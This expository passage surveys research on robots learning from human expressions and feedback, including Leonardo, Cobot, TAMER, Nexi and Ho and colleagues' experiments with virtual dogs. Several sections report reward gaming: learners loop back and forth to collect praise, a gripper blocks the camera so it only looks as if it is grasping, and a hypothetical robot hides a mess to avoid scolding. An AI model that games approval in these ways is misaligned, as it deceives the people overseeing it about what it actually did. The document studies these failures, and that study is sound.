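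This learning depends on how the tutor responds to the robot's expressions. Suppose a robot is happy half the time and sad half the time. If its tutor copies its face 80% of the time and otherwise smiles or frowns at random, 90% of the smiles it sees will come while it is happy, and it can learn what a smile means. If the tutor always picks a face at random, only half of the smiles will come while the robot is happy, and it will learn nothing. It would also learn nothing from a kind tutor who smiled when it was happy and also smiled whenever it looked sad, to cheer it up.

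Leonardo also needs a cooperative tutor at first, because it learns to copy facial expressions through imitation games. After that, the tutor only has to make the expressions, because Leonardo's engineers built in a link that puts it in the matching state when it copies one.

### Does the learner need to understand the other person?

The two robots correspond to two views of infants. On one view, which Breazeal and colleagues take from the psychologists Baldwin and Moses, social referencing shows that infants already have a simple understanding of minds and grasp that the adult is interested in something and feels a certain way about it. Leonardo's program therefore stores the person's focus of attention separately from the robot's own.

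Behaviourists think that ordinary conditioning may be enough. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras (1992) showed infants aged 9 to 12 months toys hidden under cloths. Reaching for a toy brought a reward if the mother had put her fist to her nose, but not if she had put her palms to her cheeks. Neither gesture expresses a feeling, yet the infants learned to use them as cues. The French robot supports this view because it shows that a learner can connect faces, feelings and objects without representing anyone's mind, though it does not establish that infants do it this way.

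Word learning might test whether a robot knows that an adult has a mind. In an example from the MIT Media Lab, an adult calls something "a modi" while a child is busy with a different toy. The child checks where the adult is looking and applies the word to the object there. A learner that only connected what it saw with what it heard would apply the word to the toy it was busy with. However, Boucenna and colleagues argue that joint attention, the ability to attend to the same thing as someone else, can also emerge from their simple architecture. If so, a robot could pass this test without knowing that the adult has a mind.

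A mistaken reaction would be a harder test. Suppose someone recoils from a box because she thinks there is a spider in it, but the robot has seen another person take the spider out. A robot that only links reactions to objects would learn to avoid the box, while one that tracked her beliefs could discount her reaction. Leonardo has some of the necessary ability, because MIT Media Lab also gave it a program for false-belief tasks, in which it tracks where a person wrongly thinks an object is.

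### What the researchers measured

The evidence that these robots can take over a person's feelings comes mostly from demonstrations. The 2004 paper on Leonardo describes social referencing as a scenario "currently under development". Its facial imitation results come from an animated version of the robot, because the physical one did not yet have its silicone face. A year later, in *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing*, Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal reported that Leonardo could show social referencing behaviour similar to infants'. That finding does not establish how often a stranger could make Leonardo avoid a toy.

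The French group also combined the robot head with a mobile robot and used facial expressions to teach it where to go. *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning* describes the results as satisfactory, but the experimenter made the faces, and a person who knows how the learning program works can give it unusually clear signals. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, notes that researchers commonly teach and evaluate robots they developed themselves, which leads to a style of teaching that other people would not find natural.

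Her group has better numbers for a related task. Eighteen people taught Leonardo a secret rule about which foam blocks it could use to build a figure, for example only red and blue ones. Leonardo learned the rule in 33 of 36 sessions (92%), using how people moved the blocks, not their faces. The group had first watched 36 pairs of people teach each other without speaking. The teachers shook their heads, gave a thumbs-down and occasionally slapped the learner's hand lightly, but most often they pulled bad blocks away from the learner and pushed good ones closer. Deechee's tutors did something similar when they held a forbidden cube out of reach. A robot that only watches faces would miss a lot of how people steer a learner.

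The block task also shows how a learned dislike could transfer to similar objects. When a teacher moved a green triangle away, the program lowered the odds that green blocks were good and that triangles were good, so Leonardo had reason to avoid a green square that nobody had touched. In the 2004 model of social referencing, the feeling is attached to a specific object, and it is unclear how far it would extend to a similar one.

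In that model, a learned feeling is designed to last. The tag stays in memory, so Leonardo should still avoid the toy in later encounters, but the researchers did not discover this by testing the robot after a delay.

Correcting a mistaken dislike could be difficult. Leonardo looks at the person's face because an object is new to it, and it loses this reason to look once it has tagged the object. A tutor who frowned by accident might have to get the robot's attention before smiling at the toy. The delta rule allows quick correction in principle. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 0.875 and a negative state of −1, one angry face would bring the prediction to about −0.06 and a second to about −0.53. This helps if the earlier smile was a mistake, but two angry faces about something else could also undo what the robot had learned.

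### Reacting to the wrong thing

Both robots can attach a feeling to the wrong object. Leonardo judges gaze from the direction of the head, so it could misread someone who moves only their eyes. The person may also be thinking about something that is not in the room, such as an unpaid bill, and if they frown while looking at a toy, they would appear to Leonardo to dislike the toy.

Tutors prevent some of these errors. Breazeal found that people teaching the robot Leonardo to operate a control panel waited for it to make eye contact before giving the next cue, and adjusted their cues to fit what it was looking at. But these people were teaching deliberately. At home, people mostly react without meaning to teach, and they do not check first whether the robot is looking at the right thing.

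*Social Referencing Disambiguation with Robot Mental Imagery for Domestic Service Robots* (2025) adds visual mental imagery to a social referencing program to help household robots make sensible decisions in ambiguous situations and learn from the people they work with.

### Why a dislike is not a prohibition

Suppose Leonardo worked perfectly and was reaching for Casey's mug when Casey frowned at it. Leonardo would tag the mug as bad and leave it alone from then on, without needing a reward, because the feeling leads directly to avoidance. It would avoid the mug even when nobody was home, and so appear to pass the empty-room test for valuing a norm.

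But Leonardo would have learned nothing about who may use the mug. It would avoid the mug even if Casey asked for it, and it would pick up Casey's other mug. It also could not tell disapproval from fear. If Casey frowned because the mug was full of boiling water, Leonardo would store much the same tag. Panella-Peral (2020) notes that most studies of social referencing in infants have examined non-verbal signals of this kind, which show that an adult has a negative feeling about something but not why.

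The tag would also leave out whose feeling it was. A norm belongs to a group, and some psychologists think children pick up a group's values when the people around them all react the same way, for instance to someone who talks with their mouth full. To learn from this, a robot would have to notice that many people share the reaction, so that it doesn't count one person's dislike of broccoli as a norm.

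Most norms concern actions, and the same object can be used in both good and bad ones. It is fine to cut bread with a knife but not to wave the knife at a guest, and a robot that had learned to dislike the knife would do neither. A dislike can even keep a robot from doing its job. If everyone wrinkles their nose at the rubbish, a robot that takes over their disgust will not take it out.

A robot can link a person's expression either to the place it is in or to what it is doing. *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning* compares the two approaches. In the first, a mobile robot linked the experimenter's angry face to a place and quickly learned to avoid that place. In the second, the robot used the expressions as feedback on its behavior, and learned which way to move from each place until it could reach a goal from anywhere around it. The second approach took longer,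 but the first seemed unsuitable for teaching the robot to reach a place. This is probably because a robot can leave a bad place in almost any direction, but to reach a good one it must know which way to go.

A robot that gets feedback on its actions could learn not to grab the mug, without learning to dislike it. It would still have to work out which part of the action the person objected to. Casey's frown might mean that the robot should not take the mug, that it should ask first, or only that it was moving too fast.

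## Training a robot with approval and disapproval

A tutor can judge a robot's action, rather than an object, by saying "good" or "bad" just after it. The simplest way for the robot to learn from this is to turn each "good" into a positive number and each "bad" into a negative one, then use these numbers as the reward in reinforcement learning. The tutor needs no programming skills, and existing reinforcement learning methods can use the numbers unchanged. However, people don't give approval in the way these methods assume.

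### Cobot, the chat-room agent

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early learner of this kind, a software agent with no body called Cobot. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chatted as characters in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics in one of four ways, introduce two users to each other, comment on the atmosphere, or start one of two kinds of "roll call". A roll call was a LambdaMOO word game in which a user announced, for example, that they were tired of some news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

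Users could reward or punish Cobot with two dedicated commands. Cobot also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment, because users had been hugging and spanking it long before it could learn from feedback. It applied all feedback to its most recent action. It learned separate preferences for each user, and chose what to do by combining the preferences of the users present. This kept a few enthusiastic trainers from deciding how Cobot behaved around everyone else.

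Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, called User M in the paper, gave feedback 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for M with a probability of 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the atmosphere, and Cobot learned to choose these for S with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice among the nine actions. For the vast majority of users, Cobot learned to choose almost at random.

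Cobot also learned a few preferences that depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot stored this preference, which resembles a rule of good manners, only as a change in the odds of an action when User O was in the room.

When User M or User S came in, Cobot did more of what they liked, and when they left, it went back to a more even mixture. It therefore learned what particular people enjoyed, but had no way to represent what LambdaMOO users expected of each other.

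Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although a successful reinforcement learner should collect more reward as it learns. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users of LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them at first could later annoy them. And once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it. User M and User S gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned to do what they rewarded.

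Isbell and colleagues therefore measured success by how well Cobot's behaviour matched each user's pattern of rewards, and for User M the match was nearly perfect. This shows that the learning worked, but not that M still enjoyed the roll calls in October, because bored and satisfied users both stop giving feedback and Cobot's program had no way to distinguish between them.

### Sophie's Kitchen

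Cobot's users came and went as they liked, which made it hard to study how they taught. To study how people teach, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which players used reward and punishment to train a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by reinforcement learning.

The players who trained Sophie gave much more praise than blame. Knox and Stone report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that 16 of the 18 gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session. A learner usually performs worst at the start, so one would expect the most punishment then.

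Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that players gave Sophie rewards for future actions as well as past ones. A standard reinforcement learner cannot interpret a reward in this way. Suppose Sophie has just put down a spoon, and the player gives a reward to encourage it to pick up the bowl next. The program credits the reward to putting down the spoon, so Sophie becomes more likely to put down spoons.

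Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the learner to suit the players. They gave people a separate way to guide Sophie's next action, so people no longer had to use reward for this. In a second study, the version with guidance learned significantly better on several measures. They also made Sophie's behaviour show more of the learning process and respond better to errors. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people adjusted their teaching as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. Researchers therefore cannot assume that feedback recorded with one program matches what people would give another.

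### TAMER: predicting approval instead of collecting it

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, developed a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict how the tutor would react to each action it could take now, and takes the one with the best predicted reaction, rather than trying to collect as much approval as possible over time.

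Knox, Stone and Breazeal explain in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that a person who judges an action already takes its long-term effects into account. If a tutor praises a robot for stepping towards the door, the praise reflects that the step will help it get there. The robot therefore does not have to work out the later consequences, as it would with ordinary reward. It only has to allow for the short time the tutor needs to react and press a button.

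TAMER takes three steps to build a model, H(s, a), that predicts the feedback the tutor would give for action a in state s.

First, the program works out which actions each button press was about. In the version that Knox and colleagues tested on a robot, the program treated each press as a response to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the robot stopped moving forward and began to turn half a second before the tutor pressed "good", each action took up half of the window, so the program would add 0.5 to the record for each.

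Second, it uses these records to predict feedback in new situations. The robot version used a nearest-neighbour method, like Deechee's, with separate records for each action. If it has n records of an action, it looks up the k that were made in the most similar states, where k is the square root of n, rounded down. Before averaging them, it multiplies each by a factor that shrinks with the distance d between the old state and the present one:

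factor = the larger of 1 − d/2 and 1/(1 + 5d)

For example, if the robot has nine records of moving forward, k is 3. If the three closest records are +1, +1 and −1, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the factors are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The prediction is (0.95 + 0.9 − 0.8)/3, or 0.35. Because the records are shrunk towards zero, one or two early punishments don't make the robot avoid an action everywhere.

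Third, the program chooses the action with the highest prediction. If it predicts 0.35 for moving forward, 0.1 for staying still and −0.4 for turning either way, the robot moves forward. The tutor may or may not react, and then the cycle starts again. The robot usually doesn't need to try other actions at random, because the tutor can punish it until it does something else.

In the third step, TAMER chooses an action the way a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 would, ignoring future reward. Researchers call such a learner myopic. An ordinary reinforcement learner would instead choose the action with the highest expected return.

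### Five behaviours for Nexi

Knox and colleagues tried TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot with an expressive face. The tutor carried the kind of remote control that people use for presentations, with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and the program knew only the distance and direction of one object, which the tutor could move around. By changing nothing except the feedback and the way he moved the object, the tutor taught Nexi five different behaviours:

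| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes of active training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faced away from the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object was near its front, and otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
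| Magnetic control | Move away from the object if it was close behind, and otherwise stay still | 7.3 |

The first behaviour may have taken longest because the tutor had less practice and a worse strategy when he taught it than when he taught the others, rather than because it was harder. The tutor was Knox, who invented the method, so these times don't show how long someone else would need.

Most of the failed sessions went wrong because the tutor and the program had different information. The room's cameras could track the object only within a certain range, and when the tutor moved it out of range, the program kept using its last known position. The tutor then praised or punished Nexi for its response to the object's actual position, while the program recorded the feedback for the old one. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object, and the tutor then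 taught the remaining four behaviours successfully in consecutive sessions.

Keeping a conversational distance is the closest of the five to a social norm, because people expect others not to stand too close and may step back or complain when someone does. Nexi learned to stop at roughly the right distance, but from an object on the floor rather than a person. It learned the behaviour but none of the facts that make it a norm, because its program had no input that distinguished a person from a box, or a stranger from a friend who had asked it to come closer.

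### Stepping back to earn more praise

A learner that adds up future approval has a problem that TAMER avoids. Suppose a robot stands three steps from a door, and the tutor wants it to go there. The tutor gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.2 for each step back, and the session ends when the robot arrives. If γ is 0.95, walking straight to the door earns

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.85

The robot could instead step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. Each pair of steps earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81, and each pair counts 0.95² times as much as the one before, so the total is

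0.81 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 8.3

The robot that best maximizes its return will therefore never reach the door. Even one step away, it would earn only 1 by finishing, but a total of about 7.7 by turning back and entering the loop, including the immediate 0.2 penalty. To get the robot through the door, the tutor would have to offer a final reward of more than 7.7, or punish each backward step with more than about 0.85. With γ = 1, the robot could earn unlimited reward in the loop, so no final reward would be large enough.

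With γ = 0, the robot compares only the immediate reactions to its two options, +1 for going forward and −0.2 for going back. It therefore goes forward at each of the three steps and reaches the door.

The tutor in this example acts reasonably. Most people would praise progress warmly and correct a backward step gently. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal. Almost everyone rewarded the dog for walking along the path and for reaching the goal. Standard reinforcement learning programs controlled some of the dogs. These dogs went back to an earlier part of the path to earn the same rewards again, and people kept rewarding them.

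Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and they traced it to trainers' tendency to praise more than they blame, which had already appeared in Sophie's Kitchen. They looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

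In their first test, Knox and Stone took models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained the simulated car and used the models' predictions as the reward for a reinforcement learner. They varied γ and measured how quickly the car reached the top of the hill. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners often performed well at first, then got worse at the task as they collected more of the predicted approval. The researchers watched five of the cars, and each was repeating the same movements.

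These people had trained myopic agents and might have given different feedback to a learner that counted future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second test in which trainers could adapt their feedback to the learner. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to navigate a 30-square maze, and assigned each person a learner with one of five values of γ, from 0 to 1. The higher γ was, the fewer robots learned to reach the goal. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006) and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not (p = 0.44), but each group had only seven to ten people.

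Some trainers adapted. One, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Those who succeeded with higher values of γ tended to give less praise relative to blame. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who gave mostly punishment, left at least one loop that would have earned the robot a net reward.

### Two ways out of the loop

One solution is to set γ to 0, as TAMER does, but then the tutor has to teach the right action everywhere instead of just the goal. If somebody puts a chair in the robot's usual path to the door, a myopic robot has only learned that each step along that path earns approval. It has no reason to find a way around the chair until the tutor praises the first step of a detour, which might lead away from the door.

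To keep γ high, Knox and Stone made the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. The robot returns to the start, and the program counts the approval it earns on the next trip as a consequence of finishing the current one. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) describes this method, and *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) covers it at greater length.

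The door example shows why this helps. If the robot goes back to the start each time it reaches the door, it can earn +1 at every step by walking to the door repeatedly. With γ = 0.95, its return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, compared with 8.3 for stepping back and forth. The robot that maximizes its return now walks to the door, although the tutor's feedback has not changed.

When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, the robots generally did well at every γ below 1. Further tests suggested that the learners with a high γ had learned the sequence of steps to the goal and also something about where it was. This would help them if the maze changed or they started from an unfamiliar square.

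The maze was small enough for the program to recalculate its expected return for every square about forty times per step. That is impossible in most real settings, so many programs update their estimates mainly for situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tested learners of this kind, frequent praise again caused problems, even when the task had no end. This is probably because such a program learns how much reward a nearby loop gives before it learns that going on to the goal gives more. Resetting the task therefore solves the problem in a small maze but might not in a house.

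### When the praise stops

Cobot's users gave less feedback as it learned, and the effect depends on how the program interprets silence. If a tutor stops praising a robot for leaving Casey's mug alone, the silence might mean the tutor no longer cares about the mug, or that they now take good behaviour for granted.

TAMER has used both rules for handling silence. In the maze experiment, it updated its model at every step, so a step without feedback counted as zero. It updated its models of the people who trained the car only when feedback arrived. Suppose a robot has learned to predict +1 for leaving the mug alone, and its program moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards each new result. If silence counts as zero, the prediction falls to 0.8 after one silent occasion, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. If the program ignores silence, the prediction stays at 1.

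The robot keeps leaving the mug alone as the approval it predicts for doing so falls, as long as it predicts even less for any other action. But once that prediction is down to 0.11, if the tutor praises the robot once for picking up a mug and the prediction for that action rises from 0 to 0.2, the robot will start picking up mugs.

Ho and colleagues cite the paper on Cobot for the claim that machines often unlearn their training. But the paper reports that Cobot's users gave less feedback while its behaviour still matched their preferences. This is evidence that people give less praise over time, but it doesn't show that the machine's behaviour gets worse as a result. The argument about unlearning rests on how the programs work, as in the example of the mug.

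Nexi's remote control had a button that switched learning off, after which the robot kept doing what it had learned without further praise. Nexi resembled Allen, the student who went on writing clear sentences after his mentor stopped reading his work. But Nexi's behaviour lasted because someone had stopped the program from changing, which also prevented the robot from learning from new complaints. Its persistence does not settle whether trained approval could ever become a value, as it seems to have done for Allen.

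People also tend to react to breaches of norms when they discover them, which may be much later. If the robot takes Casey's mug to the sink and Casey scolds it ten minutes later, TAMER will attribute the scolding to whatever the robot was doing in the last second, such as vacuuming the hall. A learner that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards would do little better. If it takes one step per second and γ is 0.99, a scolding worth −5 that arrives 600 steps later reduces the return for taking the mug by only about 0.01. Because the scolding is given as a number, it can't specify that Casey is objecting to the removal of the mug, as a sentence could.

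### Approval for how things look

Tutors can only approve or disapprove of what they see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked better. A program learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learner used the predictions as its reward. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated gripper that people were trying to teach to grasp an object. The gripper learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

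The people watching approved of clips in which the gripper appeared to be holding the object, and the learner found an easier way to produce such clips than grasping the object. As far as this example shows, it had no plan to deceive anyone.

Setting γ to 0 would not fix this. It stops a learner from collecting the same approval many times, but here the approval itself was mistaken. A TAMER agent would also move its hand in front of the object if its tutor had praised that.

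A household robot could similarly avoid a scolding by pushing the mess into a cupboard, or by hiding the pieces of Casey's mug after breaking it. Adding a camera to the cupboard would help as the depth cues did, by letting people see more of what the robot does. But the robot would still be learning to get approval from whoever is watching.

### Live teaching in newer robots

More recent work has paid a lot of attention to when a robot learns and what the tutor can see of its learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, compared 20 studies of people teaching robots, chosen from the 195 references of an earlier survey. They sorted the studies by how closely the robot's learning followed the teaching, on a scale from no learning from the interaction to continuous learning. Between these extremes, the robot learned once,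 after the session, or in stages during it.

The best results came from robots that kept learning on their own while a person gave feedback at selected moments. Some of these robots asked for help at particular points in a task, and in one system the researchers limited how many times the person could demonstrate or evaluate an action. In one study in the review, a robot that started learning on its own and then asked for examples learned faster than one that received all its demonstrations beforehand. Its teachers also repeated themselves less and reported a lower mental workload. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of feedback mattered more than the amount.

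A robot that asks for feedback when it would be useful improves on Cobot and the first TAMER agents, which relied on people to decide when to react. It depends less on the tutor's patience, and the tutor's silence at other times is easier to interpret. However, the review covers demonstrations, corrections and preferences as well as praise and blame, and its 20 varied studies can show a pattern but not how much each change helped.

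Tutors still find it difficult to tell what a robot has learned. In several of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it look as if it was learning. People exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it. The MIT group had made Sophie's behaviour more revealing so that people could teach it better. These studies show that similar signals can mislead people just as easily when the robot isn't learning. Dallas and colleagues recommend that designers match such signals to what the robot is learning.

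## What tutors mean by praise, punishment and instruction

A two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time, and his delighted parents give him candy. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded him for it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish between treating praise and punishment as outcomes to seek or avoid and treating them as messages about whether an action was right.

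The programs that walked back and forth to get more praise treated feedback as reward. If people mean feedback as a message, those programs misinterpreted it, and a program that interprets it as intended should be easier to teach.

### Two ways to learn from the same praise

Ho and colleagues defined a learner for each interpretation. The reward-maximizing learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that uses the tutor's feedback as its reward.

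The action-signalling learner tries to work out what the tutor is teaching. A policy is a complete plan that gives an action for every state, and the learner's unknown is the target policy, π*, which the tutor has in mind. It starts with a probability for each possible policy and updates these probabilities after every piece of feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

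Here h is the history so far, f₁ is the feedback for action a₁ in state s₁, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after the first is the probability that a tutor teaching π* would have given that feedback. In the simplest version, tutors reward correct actions and punish incorrect ones. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct.

Suppose a robot thinks its tutor is equally likely to want Casey's mug cleared or left alone. It expects a correct action to bring praise 90% of the time and a scolding otherwise, and the reverse for an incorrect action. If the robot leaves the mug and the tutor praises it, the probability that the tutor wants the mug left alone rises from 50% to 90%. If the tutor praises it again for leaving the mug, the probability rises to about 99%. If the tutor then stays silent for a month, the probability doesn't change, as long as the robot assumes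 that tutors are equally likely to stay silent whichever behaviour they want.

When the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, the two learners behave the same way. They differ in tasks with several steps, where a tutor who praises every correct step may create a loop that earns more praise than finishing the task. The action-signalling learner has little reason to repeat the loop, because praise for a step it has already learned is correct gives it almost no new information.

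The two readings therefore predict different behavior from tutors. Tutors who expect a learner to collect rewards should avoid creating loops it can repeat for more reward, either by rewarding it only when it finishes or by punishing backward steps heavily. They have no reason to worry about such loops if they are using rewards and punishments to send messages.

### Training virtual dogs and children

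Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), tested these predictions with 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. The participants saw a yard of nine square tiles, arranged three by three. They had to teach dogs to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right by going up the left edge and then along the top. The other four tiles were a garden, which the dogs had to stay out of.

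Each participant watched 24 different dogs make one move each, and together the moves covered every possible step in the yard. After each move, the participant set a slider between "a mild but uncomfortable shock" and "a few delicious treats", with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1.

The researchers then added up the feedback a dog would receive for following the path to the top, cutting down through the garden and returning to the start. The total for this loop averaged +1.20, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Participants did not seem to think that scolding would deter a dog. When asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

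The 2019 article reanalyses this experiment and sorts the participants by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message reading predicts. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither reading predicts. They may have been teaching an easier lesson first, such as "stay on the path". The other eight fell into several small groups.

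Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants, because physical feedback might seem more like a reward and verbal feedback more like a message. Half the participants used a physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a verbal scale, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The results were almost the same. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal scale created at least one profitable loop.

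In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of feedback, perform perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the loop on day eight. Tutors still gave the loop an average of +0.67. When 41 other people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. They still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before. This is the weakest part of the case for reading feedback as a message, since these tutors eventually came close to removing the incentive to loop. However, a tutor worried about the loop could have removed that incentive on the first day by punishing the dog more for entering the garden.

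The most demanding test used simulated dogs that actually learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six programs over ten simulated days. Four programs maximized reward and two were action-signalling learners. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went on to their destination. The others often turned back to get more praise. Among the reward-maximizers, those that could plan ahead did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that let them collect praise repeatedly.

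People did not praise the intermediate steps less because of this. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead than to those that did not. The pattern was the same in the third, where the learner was a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

These experiments show that people's feedback works well as messages but badly as incentives. They are less conclusive about which of the two people intend. Someone might want to offer an incentive but be bad at it, since it takes some planning to notice that a learner praised for stepping forward can step back and then forward again to get more praise.

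*Punishment* gives more direct evidence about intentions. In its four experiments, people expected a punishment that carried a message but left the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that left the offender worse off, and in some situations they preferred the one that only carried a message. They also expected how much someone learns from a punishment to depend on how easy its intended message is to infer.

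Both readings can be true. Ho and colleagues note that nobody would use a shock to mean "well done", so the message depends partly on the punishment being unpleasant. They tested only the teachers, and leave open whether real children and dogs take feedback as a message, or whether parents create loops that their children exploit.

### Why a lesson can outlast the praise

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that learners usually benefit from reading feedback as a message, because the teacher may already know things that would take the learner a long time to discover. Allen, the student who keeps writing short, clear sentences after his mentor stops reading his work, could have learned from his mentor's praise either that such sentences bring praise or that they are good writing.

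He could have learned from the praise that clear sentences lead to something he already wants, such as readers who understand him. Ho and colleagues call this "value feedback" because the praise gives information about the value of writing clearly, in the technical sense of its expected return.

Or the praise could have changed what he finds rewarding, so that he now enjoys clear sentences for their own sake. Ho and colleagues call this "reward update" and equate it with internalization. They think this happened to Allen, who did not care for short sentences at first.

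How long a lesson lasts depends on what the learner takes from the praise. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn his praise, she will gradually stop when he is no longer there to give it. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing leads to something good, she will go on sharing for a while without him, because his absence gives her no reason to think he was wrong. She may discover that sharing brings lasting friendships, but if she never finds any benefit, the habit will fade. If sharing has become rewarding in itself, she doesn't need to find a further benefit, and she may even look for new ways to share.

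A learner can also use a message to judge actions other than the one it follows. For example, a mother might scold her toddler for climbing onto a chair because from there he could reach the kitchen counter and a butcher's knife. If he takes the scolding as a comment on his plan to get the knife, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are bad too. A learner that only linked the scolding to whatever was nearby might become wary of the refrigerator, which has no part in the plan.

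To make these inferences, the learner must recognize that feedback is deliberate and work out what the other person has in mind. Ho and colleagues think this explains why other animals so rarely teach with reward and punishment. Adult meerkats teach their pups by giving them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but there is little good evidence that other animals train their young by rewarding and punishing them.

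The evidence that children learn in this way is mostly indirect. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only been offered the vegetable or had not taken part in the tasting. This doesn't show that they had read the stickers as messages, because they may have grown used to the vegetable by eating more of it during the experiment.

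### COACH: feedback on improvement

A parent who claps when a toddler gets half the soup into their mouth would not clap if a ten-year-old did the same. The simplest action-signalling model does not account for this difference, because in it an action is right or wrong regardless of what the learner did before.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether tutors of a virtual dog make this kind of adjustment. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. A "bad" dog walked straight through them, an "alright" dog avoided them by a long detour, and a "good" dog avoided them by the shortest route. Each participant watched one of these dogs walk twice. On the third walk every dog took the long detour, and the researchers compared the feedback, from −50 to 50, that participants gave for its first step.

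| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the same step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. This is a problem for TAMER, which predicts one reaction to each action in each state and so would treat the two kinds of feedback as contradictory.

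MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy for the first action too. The advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does.

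Suppose the tutor values grabbing a mug without asking at 0, asking while already lifting it at 4, and asking first at 10. If the robot almost always grabs mugs without asking, V is about 0, so asking while lifting one has an advantage of about 4 and the tutor praises it. Once the robot almost always asks first, V is about 10, so asking while lifting has an advantage of about −6 and the tutor complains. Asking first now has an advantage of about 0, so the tutor says nothing.

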